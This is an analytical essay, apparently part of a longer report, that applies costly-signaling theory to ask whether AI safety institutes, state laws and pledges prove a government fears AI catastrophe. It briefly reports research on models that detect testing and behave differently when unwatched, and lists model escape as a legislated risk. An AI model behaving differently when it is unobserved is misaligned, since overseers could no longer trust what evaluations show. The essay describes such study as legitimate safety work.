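# Domestic AI restraint as proof that a government fears AI catastrophe

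## What a government would have to prove, and how costs can prove it

Domestic AI restraint means government measures that limit or burden AI development within the country's own borders. A government may fund institutes that test AI systems for dangers, put legal duties on the companies that build them, make public pledges, or slow development outright. Governments do these things partly for their own citizens, but rivals also look at them to judge whether a government means it when it warns that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. This question matters most between the United States and China, which have the world's strongest AI companies.

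It is hard to judge whether a government's warning about AI catastrophe is sincere, because two quite different kinds of government would give the same warning. A *fearful state* believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that would also strike itself, and it wants development to slow, including at home if necessary. An *ambitious state* does not have this fear and wants its rivals to slow down while it carries on. Claiming to be afraid is an easy way to try for that. A rival that hears the warning can ask for proof, as Beijing did in August 2026, but then somebody has to work out what would count as proof.

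A rival may doubt that a government's fear of AI catastrophe is real. It may accept the fear but doubt that the government will act on it, since a legislature, an industry or the next election can overrule a frightened leader. Or it may doubt that the government would refrain from exploiting a larger lead if the rival slowed down. Evidence that addresses one of these three doubts often doesn't reduce the others. For example, a government could sincerely fear AI and still be a danger to a rival that slowed down, because it trusts its own engineers more than anyone else's and concludes that the safest course is to develop it first.

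### Why words carry little

Game theorists call warnings of this kind *cheap talk*, meaning statements a speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not they are true. The term doesn't imply dishonesty. A fearful state's sincere warnings are cheap talk too, so they can't by themselves prove that it is afraid.

*Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) points to models in which cheap talk about several issues at once conveys information that talk about a single issue could not. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains why this works between open adversaries. A state that admits to caring less about one issue gives up its chance of getting its way on that issue, which makes its claim to care about the other more believable. In the 1960s, for example, the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to stand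 firm over Berlin more credible. This does little to help a government reassure a rival. Such a government wants the rival to think that they agree on whatever the rival values most, so if they disagree, it has a strong incentive to misstate its priorities.

### Costs that only one kind of sender will pay

The best-known answer came from labour economics. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant claims to be good. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analysed how education could help the employer judge, on the deliberately extreme assumption that schooling adds nothing to productivity. Schooling can still inform the employer if less able people need more money, time or effort to complete it. At the right level of schooling, only the more able applicants find the diploma worth getting, so the employer can use it to identify them.

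A *costly signal* is an action that informs others about the sender's beliefs or intentions because a sender who only professed them would find it too costly to copy. When only a fearful government would take a measure, the signal *separates*. When an ambitious government would take it too, the signal *pools*, and a rival learns nothing from seeing it. The size of the cost does not determine which happens, so a government could spend billions on AI safety and prove nothing if an ambitious government would willingly have spent the same.

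In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) applied the idea to relations between states and distinguished two kinds of costly signal. *Sinking costs* means taking a loss now that the sender can't recover whatever it does later; mobilising troops is the usual example. *Tying hands* means arranging to suffer a loss only if the sender later breaks its word. The standard case is a public threat or promise that exposes a leader to *audience costs*, the political damage at home or abroad from going back on a public commitment. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces hand-tying, the older of the two ideas, to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s was looking for ways to make American security commitments believable.

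In Fearon's model, a defender and a challenger dispute something, and neither knows how much the other values it. The defender chooses how large a signal to send, and the challenger sees it and decides whether to challenge. If the challenger does, the defender either fights, which is costly for both, or backs down. The two versions of the game differ only in when the defender bears the cost of its signal. A defender that sinks costs bears it whatever happens, while one that ties its hands bears it only if it backs down.

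Fearon finds that in equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other is doing, leaders never bluff, meaning they never send a signal and then back down when challenged. The reasoning is easiest to see with tied hands. A leader who means to fight will never incur the penalty for backing down, and so may as well make it as large as possible. A modest signal therefore looks like weakness, and a bluffer has to risk the full penalty to be convincing. Fearon also finds that leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands brings a greater risk of war. An honest leader who ties hands avoids the up-front expense of the signal but finds it harder to back down once committed.

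The logic that rules out bluffing in Fearon's model does not operate in every real case, which Fearon himself called a puzzle. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) partly explains why. Mobilisation sinks costs, because the troops must be paid for whatever happens, and it also ties hands, because it raises the chance of winning a war. In a model with both effects, bluffing is possible in equilibrium. Most AI measures also combine the two effects, so a rival cannot assume that a government is sincere just because it has borne some cost.

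### Instalments and refunds

Most later work used only Fearon's two types of signal. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that these types combine two distinctions, whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterward. The two distinctions give four combinations, two of which had no name.

| | Paid whatever the sender does | Depends on what the sender does |
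|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sinking costs | Reducible costs |
| Paid later | Instalment costs | Tying hands |

*Instalment costs* are payments due in the future whatever the sender does. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. A rival may discount the upkeep because it lies in the future and the sender might stop paying. Where stopping is easy, the sender also needs some hand-tying to make the instalments credible. This applies to any AI agency that depends on an annual budget.

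*Reducible costs* are costs that a sender pays now and recovers if it does what it said it would. Quek's main examples concern threats. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money now but would suffer less if it carried out a threat to fight. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet intelligence picked up an order to prepare American hospitals for casualties, and the report reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, just before he wrote to propose a settlement. A promise of restraint needs a cost that the government recovers by holding back. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that a state could place money or computing hardware with a third party and forfeit it if it broke its promise. They concede that governments have hardly any experience with such arrangements.

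In December 2017 Quek tried out all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Every participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. In the sunk-cost version, for instance, X had paid the cost and could not recover it whether or not it carried out the threat. Participants judged how likely X was to go through with it, on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average scores were these:

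| Kind of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a high cost made the threat clearly more believable than no cost. For instalment costs, the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 could be chance, and only the difference between high and low costs was statistically significant, narrowly. A low cost helped only when it was reducible. For the other kinds, threats with a low cost were rated slightly less believable than costless ones. These drops could also be chance, but the lack of any improvement fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. Even a costless threat was credible to 54% of those who read about one in the sunk-cost experiment.

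These numbers deserve some caution. The scores for a cost of zero range from 3.11 to 4.45, although zero means the same thing in every row, so the wording alone moved people by more than a point. Much of the steep rise in scores for reducible costs comes from their low starting point, since at the highest cost level they only match the scores for tying hands. The participants were also members of the American public judging a threat of war between unnamed countries. Quek cites research in which elites responded to costly signals much as the public did, which makes it a little more reasonable to apply the results to governments. But none of the participants judged a promise of restraint, about AI or anything else.

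### The four costs applied to AI

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applied Quek's scheme to AI. Its examples of tying hands included unilateral policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test AI models. Sunk costs included licensing and registration requirements for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities. Instalment costs included continuing verification of AI systems and tools to account for the chips in data centres. Reducible costs included investments in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can more easily follow. The paper's three case studies covered military AI, the American government's promotion of "democratic AI" with built-in respect for civil liberties and privacy, and how companies released large language models.

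CSET acknowledged that governments send some signals unintentionally, that a company may count costs differently from the state that hosts it, and that making a signal visible can conflict with privacy and security. But its list sorts measures by when their costs are incurred, while Spence's argument depends on who would be unwilling to bear them. A company that wants to sell reliable products has good reason to make its models interpretable whether or not anyone fears a catastrophe. A licensing system puts much of its cost on firms, and an ambitious government might welcome it as a way to control them. Both measures have some value as signals, but the classification cannot show that either one distinguishes governments that fear a catastrophe from those that don't.

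### Why reassurance is harder than threatening

Fearon's and Quek's examples are mostly about threats, where the sender wants to look more dangerous than the rival thinks it is. A state that says it fears AI wants to look less dangerous, and Yoder argues that the same tools work less well for that purpose.

A state often loses nothing by making an honest threat, but honest reassurance usually leaves it more vulnerable. A leader who really will fight can safely promise it in public, and can later use any weapons bought to make the point. Cutting forces, passing up an easy expansion or accepting an arms agreement that favours the other side all leave a peaceful state more exposed to its rival or to third parties. Peaceful states therefore hesitate to send strong signals, and an aggressive state can easily copy the weak ones they do send. Leaders can also tie their hands by making public commitments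 that voters would punish them for breaking, but this works less well for reassurance because voters appear less willing to punish a broken assurance than a broken threat.

Shifts in power make a state's intentions harder to judge. A state that expects to grow stronger has reason to behave well for now, whatever its plans, so that nobody tries to stop its rise. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but American observers knew it would have behaved the same way if it did want to, and the United States hedged. The problem is acute in a race for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because each side expects the technology to make the winner more powerful.

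Motives are also hard to read. China might be pushing into the South China Sea to gain natural resources or military position, to control shipping, or to satisfy national feeling, and the United States would care far more about some of these motives than others. A law on AI companies is similarly hard for foreign observers to interpret. It may come from fear of catastrophe, worry about jobs or children, or a wish to rein in rich firms.

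Yoder acknowledges that reassurance is still possible despite these problems. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute between scholars who think states must assume the worst about one another and others who think peaceful states can always find a signal that is costly enough to be credible but safe enough to risk. The second view depends on a condition from Kydd (2000), *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, that trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Fear of an AI catastrophe could create this difference in willingness. A state that believes in the danger gains some safety from its own restraint and more when its rival slows down, while a state without that fear can gain only a competitive advantage.

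### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A state has a lead in AI that it values at V = 100. It can take a measure at home that gives up a share d of the lead, a loss of dV. The state puts the chance of a catastrophe at p, and it would lose L = 1000 if one happened. The measure removes a share r = 0.1 of that risk. If the rival takes the measure as proof of fear, the rival slows too, which removes a further share s = 0.15 of the risk and gives either kind of state a competitive gain of A = 15.

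For the ambitious state, p = 0, so it gains nothing in safety. It gives up dV in the hope of a competitive gain, A, of 15, and will copy the measure whenever dV is below A. The fearful state, with p = 0.1, gains 0.1 × 0.1 × 1000 = 10 in safety from its own measure, 0.15 × 0.1 × 1000 = 15 in safety from the rival's slowing, and the same competitive gain of 15, for a total of 40.

| Share of lead given up (d) | Cost | Ambitious state, which would gain 15 | Fearful state, which would gain 40 | Outcome |
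|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | acts | acts | pools |
| 0.2 | 20 | declines | acts | separates |
| 0.45 | 45 | declines | declines | nobody sends it |

Giving up a fifth of the lead (d = 0.2) is enough to prove the state's fear and persuade a sensible rival to slow down, but giving up a tenth is not. With a fifth, the fearful state loses 20 and gains 10 in safety from the measure itself. It accepts the net loss of 10 because it gains 30 when the rival slows down. Without a rival to persuade, even the fearful state would not go this far, which illustrates Yoder's point about honest senders. The state still gains the 10 in safety however the rival responds, whereas cuts in weapons often bring no such guaranteed benefit.

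At d = 0.2, any state that puts the chance of catastrophe above 2% would find the measure worthwhile, because 250p + 15 then exceeds 20. The rival can therefore rule out indifference, but it can't tell whether the government is mildly worried or terrified. Giving up three tenths of the lead would raise the threshold to 6%.

Small changes can undo the separation. If the measure also brings a benefit of 10 at home, say in votes or in protection for established firms, the ambitious state's net cost at d = 0.2 falls from 20 to 10. That is less than the 15 it gains from the rival's slowing, so it copies the measure. The separation also fails if the ambitious state would make far more use of the rival's slowing, so that the slowing is worth 50 to it and still 15 to the fearful state. The ambitious state would then copy any measure that cost less than 50, while the fearful state would adopt none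 that cost more than 40, so no measure of any size could separate them.

A pledge works differently, because the state gives up nothing at first. Suppose it promises to surrender a fifth of its lead next year, and its rival slows at once in response and cannot make up the lost time. Breaking the pledge a year later saves the ambitious state 20, so it will keep its word only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than that. But with such a penalty it would not make the pledge, since it would give up 20 to gain 15. With a penalty between 15 and 20, it would break the pledge and lose more than the 15 it had gained, so it would not make the pledge then either. With a penalty of 5, it would promise, gain 15, break the promise and come out 10 ahead. The fearful state also saves 20 by breaking the pledge but loses 10 in safety, so any penalty above 10 makes it keep its word, and it never incurs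 the penalty. The penalty must still be large enough when the pledge comes due, however, and Patell and Guest warn that a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let a state impose its will on all others and keep doing so, could make most penalties look small.

A pledge can also work without separating fearful governments from ambitious ones. If the pledge is to give up only a tenth of the lead, and the penalty for breaking it is above 10, an ambitious state will make the pledge and keep it. The rival gets the restraint but learns nothing about whether that government is afraid. That may be enough for a rival that mainly doubts whether the government will act, but it doesn't help one that wants to know whether the danger is real before slowing its own companies.

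Real signals rarely separate cleanly, and a rival has to work with probabilities. Suppose that it starts with a belief of 0.3 that the other state is fearful, and then sees a measure that a fearful state would take with probability 0.9 and an ambitious one with probability 0.6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39.

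The rival's belief barely moves. If an ambitious state had only a 0.1 probability of taking the measure, the calculation becomes 0.27 / 0.34, and the belief rises to about 0.79. The fearful state behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the rival thinks an ambitious state would have done. Not taking the measure also changes the belief. If ambitious states seldom take it, a state that doesn't take it lowers the belief from 0.3 to about 0.05.

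A government would need six measures of the weaker kind to provide as much evidence as one strong measure, and six would be enough only if each were independent evidence. Measures that come from the same ministry in the same year, for the same political reasons, are not independent.

### Five questions to ask of any measure

The quantities in the example have no agreed values in real life. No one can say what share of its lead the United States or China would give up by passing a given law. But the example shows which facts would matter, and they can be put as five questions.

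1. **Who pays?** The cost has to fall on the government whose sincerity is in doubt, or on something it badly wants to keep. The clearest case is a burden on an *AI champion*, a domestic company on which the state's position in frontier AI depends. A burden on foreign firms or on minor domestic ones gives up little of the lead.

2. **Would an ambitious state do it anyway?** This is the comparison between dV and A, after subtracting whatever the measure brings in at home.

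3. **Can the rival see it?** A sacrifice that the rival cannot observe, or whose size it cannot check, leaves its beliefs where they were, however much it hurts. A government may also find the evidence too sensitive to show.

4. **How easily can the government reverse it?** If a new leader can cancel the measure in a day, the state has given up only the progress lost in the meantime. A rival that slowed in response may not recover its own lost time so quickly.

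5. **What else explains it?** An ambitious state might shun a measure that a fearless government would still take for reasons unconnected with AI catastrophe, such as a quarrel with a particular company or pressure from voters who worry about their jobs. The more plausible such a reason looks from the rival's capital, the closer the belief stays to where it began.

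## Public money for AI safety institutes

Funding research into the dangers of AI is one of the easier things a worried government can do. Since 2023, Britain, the United States, China and at least six other countries have set up bodies for this research, usually called AI safety institutes. The money can't be recovered once spent, but a rival still has to judge whether a government that was ambitious rather than worried would have spent the same amount.

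### Britain's AI Security Institute

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. That November, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced what is now the AI Security Institute. It has roughly 100 employees, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), though the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff alone. Its staff try to make models do dangerous things, such as explaining how to produce a chemical weapon, and tell the companies what worked. They have found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because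 of its hacking skills.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, to maintain its current operations. In October, HM Treasury added £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). These are instalment costs, meaning they are paid over time, and a rival may discount them because DSIT describes its figures as a guide and says it may move money away from disappointing work.

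The institute cannot block a model, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their systems. In October 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would give it binding powers. The minister answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*). A year later the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Most of the leading companies are American, so even this clause would be little evidence of Britain's willingness to restrain its own.

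In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". In *AI Security Institute*, technology secretary Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better described what the staff had always worked on, which was weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or free speech. AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, saw a turn towards defence and national security. But Kyle warned that some risks might come "from the models themselves", and said the institute would be vital to dealing with them. Any government wants protection from terrorists and hackers who use AI, so only the warning about the models themselves bears on whether this one fears AI catastrophe.

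### The American center and its three names

The Biden administration set up the American body in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in a department statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". FedScoop, a government technology news site, saw a move away from the word "safety" and towards rapid development, but thought the main job was largely the same. Carvao (2025) also saw the emphasis shift from safety to "secure innovation".

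The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). But the center's mission, as given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is still almost word for word the one that Lutnick announced in 2025. Staff make voluntary agreements with companies and test models for help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They also assess "adversary" systems, oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and work for American "dominance" of international standards.

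The center takes part in the administration's scheme for testing frontier models before release, but it cannot block a model's release. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as saying of AI models, "we're not going to regulate it". The center's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which calls it "tiny". A loan from another government fund brought the total for 2026 to about $15 million. The center has no permanent head. One director lasted only days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months.

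In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the center's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics worry that political appointees will soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June that would establish the center in law and authorise its funding. A statute would make the spending harder to reverse, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

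### China's association

China's counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), made its debut in Paris in February 2025, while the city was hosting an international summit on AI. China was not part of the network of national institutes when that network formed, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the launch as a bid to take part in international discussions. The fullest account, Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025), draws on dozens of interviews. It describes CnAISDA as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. The coalition's main job is to represent China abroad.

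The association does not test frontier models itself, although some of its members do, and it has no evident power to block them. China's binding rules on AI companies come from other authorities. The association's budget and staff numbers are unclear. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University, and founding it may not have cost the state much, since its members already existed. It has kept its English name, but its Chinese name, which puts development first, means roughly "AI Development and Safety Research Network". In July 2026 it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and cooperation, according to Tsinghua's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

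Singer and colleagues think the leading experts in China's association are sincerely worried about catastrophe. They attribute the government's support mainly to its wish to take part in global discussions, and say its immediate priority is economic growth. If they are right, the association is a direct example of pooling, because a government that cared mostly about status and growth still found a safety institute worth having. The experts' sincerity doesn't show that the government shares their fear. Similarly, some staff at the London institute turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, but these sacrifices are evidence only of their own beliefs, since the British government did not give up a great deal itself.

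### An hour of capital spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, or roughly $84 million for every hour of the year, according to figures Fortune reported in October. The British budget of £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

| Institute and budget | Dollars a year | Companies' capital spending per dollar | Time the companies take to spend as much |
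|---|---|---|---|
| American center, regular allocation | 10 million | $74,000 | 7 minutes |
| American center, 2026 with loan | 15 million | $49,000 | 11 minutes |
| American center, White House request for 2027 | 27 million | $27,000 | 19 minutes |
| British institute, regular budget | 80 million | $9,200 | 57 minutes |

The British and American institutes together have about one dollar for every $7,700 that the four companies plan to invest. Even if Britain spent all of its extra £120 million in a single year, it alone would spend about one dollar for every $3,100 of the companies' planned investment.

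The comparison is rough because the companies' money is private, some of it pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to frontier AI, and testing a model costs less than building the data centres behind it. An institute can also be adequate for its job at very little cost. IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimated that the American center would need $84 million a year, or one hour of the companies' spending, to carry out every task the administration has given it. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill on the center, put the figure near $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

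Such a low price makes a weak signal, as the worked example in the previous section shows. There the lead was worth 100, and persuading the rival to slow down brought a competitive gain of 15. Suppose, very conservatively, that the American lead is worth only one year of the four companies' capital spending. Then $84 million is about 0.011 on the same scale. An ambitious government would pay that for a 1 in 1,300 chance of persuading Beijing to slow down, even if the institute had no other use. This overstates the sacrifice, because the money comes from taxpayers and the companies keep their lead.

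A rival may learn more from very low spending than from adequate spending, because a government that feared catastrophe would probably fund at least the tests it had asked for. To use invented numbers, if a fearful state would underfund its institute with probability 0.2 and an ambitious one with probability 0.5, a rival that saw underfunding would lower its belief that the state was fearful from 0.3 to about 0.15. In the American case, there is an innocent explanation for the low budget. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of the hacking abilities of advanced models, so the center's budget may understate what Washington spends, although secret spending cannot reassure Beijing.

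### What an ambitious government would get for the money

A government with no fear of losing control of AI would still want to know what the best models can do. IFP presents its $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter, as an exceptional return for national security, and its argument hardly depends on fear of a runaway system. The release of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught federal agencies unprepared, and weeks later the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. Britain's institute, by contrast, published findings on Mythos within six days of its announcement. For a country that does not build the leading models, such early access is worth having for cyber defence alone.

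The institutes also help governments shape the market. IFP wants a better-funded center so that American standards become the global default, and NIST speaks even more bluntly of "dominance." Beijing makes its own accusation about standards and industrial policy, but the American documents state this aim openly. The UK Treasury justified its security spending partly on the grounds that it would give investors confidence and speed up AI adoption.

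Tests of whether an AI model is dangerous often also measure how capable it is. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the American center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the questions as realistic ones whose answers could be used for good or harm. The roughly 30 frontier models that Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. That would worry a safety official, but the accuracy scores would also be useful to a ministry that wanted to know which models were good at chemistry.

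Safety research can also improve the product directly. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly as safety work, to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down exactly. OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) then applied it to the language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used much the same method to make ChatGPT.

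Even safety work with less obvious commercial appeal can be useful to companies. Researchers at the British institute study whether models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. This matters a great deal to anyone who fears losing control of AI, but a company that rents out AI agents also wants to know whether they behave differently when nobody is watching. It is hard to find a line of safety research that an ambitious government would object to funding, at least while the results oblige nobody to do anything.

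### Talent, bad news and joint tests

Skilled researchers and computing power are scarce, so an institute might take a larger share of them than its budget suggests. But the institutes look even smaller when measured by computing power. IFP's method of costing implies a little under $6 million a year for it, even in the $84 million plan. A larger share is more plausible for researchers, since a hundred specialists could matter in a young field. However, British institute staff often come from American companies, so hiring them does not weaken Britain's position in AI, and some describe their jobs as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they mean to go back.

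Publishing bad news about one's own companies could be a much stronger signal, but neither Western institute has sent it clearly. Britain's institute publishes findings about models that are mostly American, and shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies. The findings can also help business, since a report that a model is alarmingly good at hacking advertises the model. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023, although the institute had found major gaps in its models' safeguards.

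The American center has published damaging findings about Chinese models. After reports that officials had ordered the center to stop publishing its test results, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let publication continue and praised the center for exposing security flaws in the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. Yet NIST's page for the center lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, a week after the first report of the order. A reader in Beijing could easily conclude that the center publishes when the bad news is about China. More charitably, a frightened government would also keep quiet about how to misuse its most dangerous models. The silence therefore proves little about American motives, but it removes one of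 the few ways a small institute could have hurt its own side.

Testing models jointly with a rival would require a greater sacrifice, especially from the country that is ahead, because it would reveal more than it learned. American officials can already study GLM-5.2 and many other Chinese models because their developers release them openly, while Chinese testers have no such access to Mythos. Letting them examine Mythos would expose its abilities and perhaps its weaknesses, so an ambitious American government would be very reluctant to agree to joint testing, while an ambitious Chinese government would be delighted to. Agreeing to the same test could therefore be good evidence that the American government fears AI catastrophe, but almost no evidence that the Chinese government does.

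The two governments could reduce the risk by exchanging only test questions, which each would run at home. They would still give something up by sharing the questions. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that a government needs tests that models have never seen, because models learn the widely distributed ones. But the governments would give up much less than by opening up a model, so the exchange would be weaker evidence. Each side would also have to trust the scores that the other reported.

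### Spending that would separate

How much a government would have to spend to prove that it fears catastrophe depends on the kind of research. Suppose a programme costs x, on the scale where the lead is worth 100, and a share b of the cost comes back as better products, useful intelligence or influence. An ambitious state will copy the programme whenever the net cost, (1 − b)x, is less than 15, which is what it gains if the rival slows. To distinguish a fearful state from an ambitious one, the programme must cost more than 15 if nothing comes back and more than 30 if half does. If nine tenths comes back, it must cost more than 150, which is more than the whole lead is worth, so no amount of that research could prove the government's fear.

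On the same conservative assumption about the value of the lead, a cost of 15 would be $111 billion a year. The 15 is invented, so this figure is only illustrative. But even if the competitive gain were a hundredth as large, the threshold would be $1.1 billion a year with no benefits at home, or 13 times what IFP thinks the American center needs. A plausible signal would therefore cost at least billions of dollars a year, and probably far more. It would also have to take capacity away from the AI champions themselves. A government could require them to reserve a tenth or a fifth of their computing power for safety work that they could not use in products, and let foreign inspectors confirm it. Equipment that lets a rival monitor a country's data centres would be another good candidate, because an ambitious state would be paying to reveal its own activities.

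An institute's budget matters much less if it has legal power over AI companies. An American center with $10 million a year and the authority to stop a release could cost OpenAI or Anthropic more in one afternoon than a center with $84 million and only voluntary agreements would in a decade.

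## American laws on frontier AI developers

As of December 2026, no federal statute written for frontier AI gives an American agency the power to stop a release. The binding rules that target frontier developers come from three states, and only California's are in force. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have a safety accord with the White House. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. But Semafor calls the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and the companies face no penalty for missing a date, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

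### What the three states require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires reports on new models, makes developers tell the state about critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

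California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) addresses the kind of danger that a government afraid of AI catastrophe says it fears. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Worry about jobs or children would not explain this definition.

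New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) was tougher before it was amended. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. The amendment also adopted California's test for a large developer, revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

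Illinois followed in July with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), modelled largely on the other two laws. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), its main addition is a yearly audit by an outside firm, and its list of catastrophic risks includes a model escaping its developer's control. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties and dates, and a California Legislature analysis gives the penalty under SB 53.

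| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The laws apply to developers that operate in these three states, which in practice means every leading developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states have together set a national standard.

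None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Under SB 53 a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, and the Illinois auditors will check whether companies have followed their own standards. A company that promised to hold back a model until certain safeguards were ready would therefore have to wait. But companies decide what to promise, and the risk of a penalty gives them a reason to promise less.

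In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. According to a committee analysis by the California Legislature (2025), the bill would also have required safeguards and outside audits before release, and set up a state board to oversee frontier models. Governor Newsom vetoed it but agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047.

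### Eight minutes of revenue

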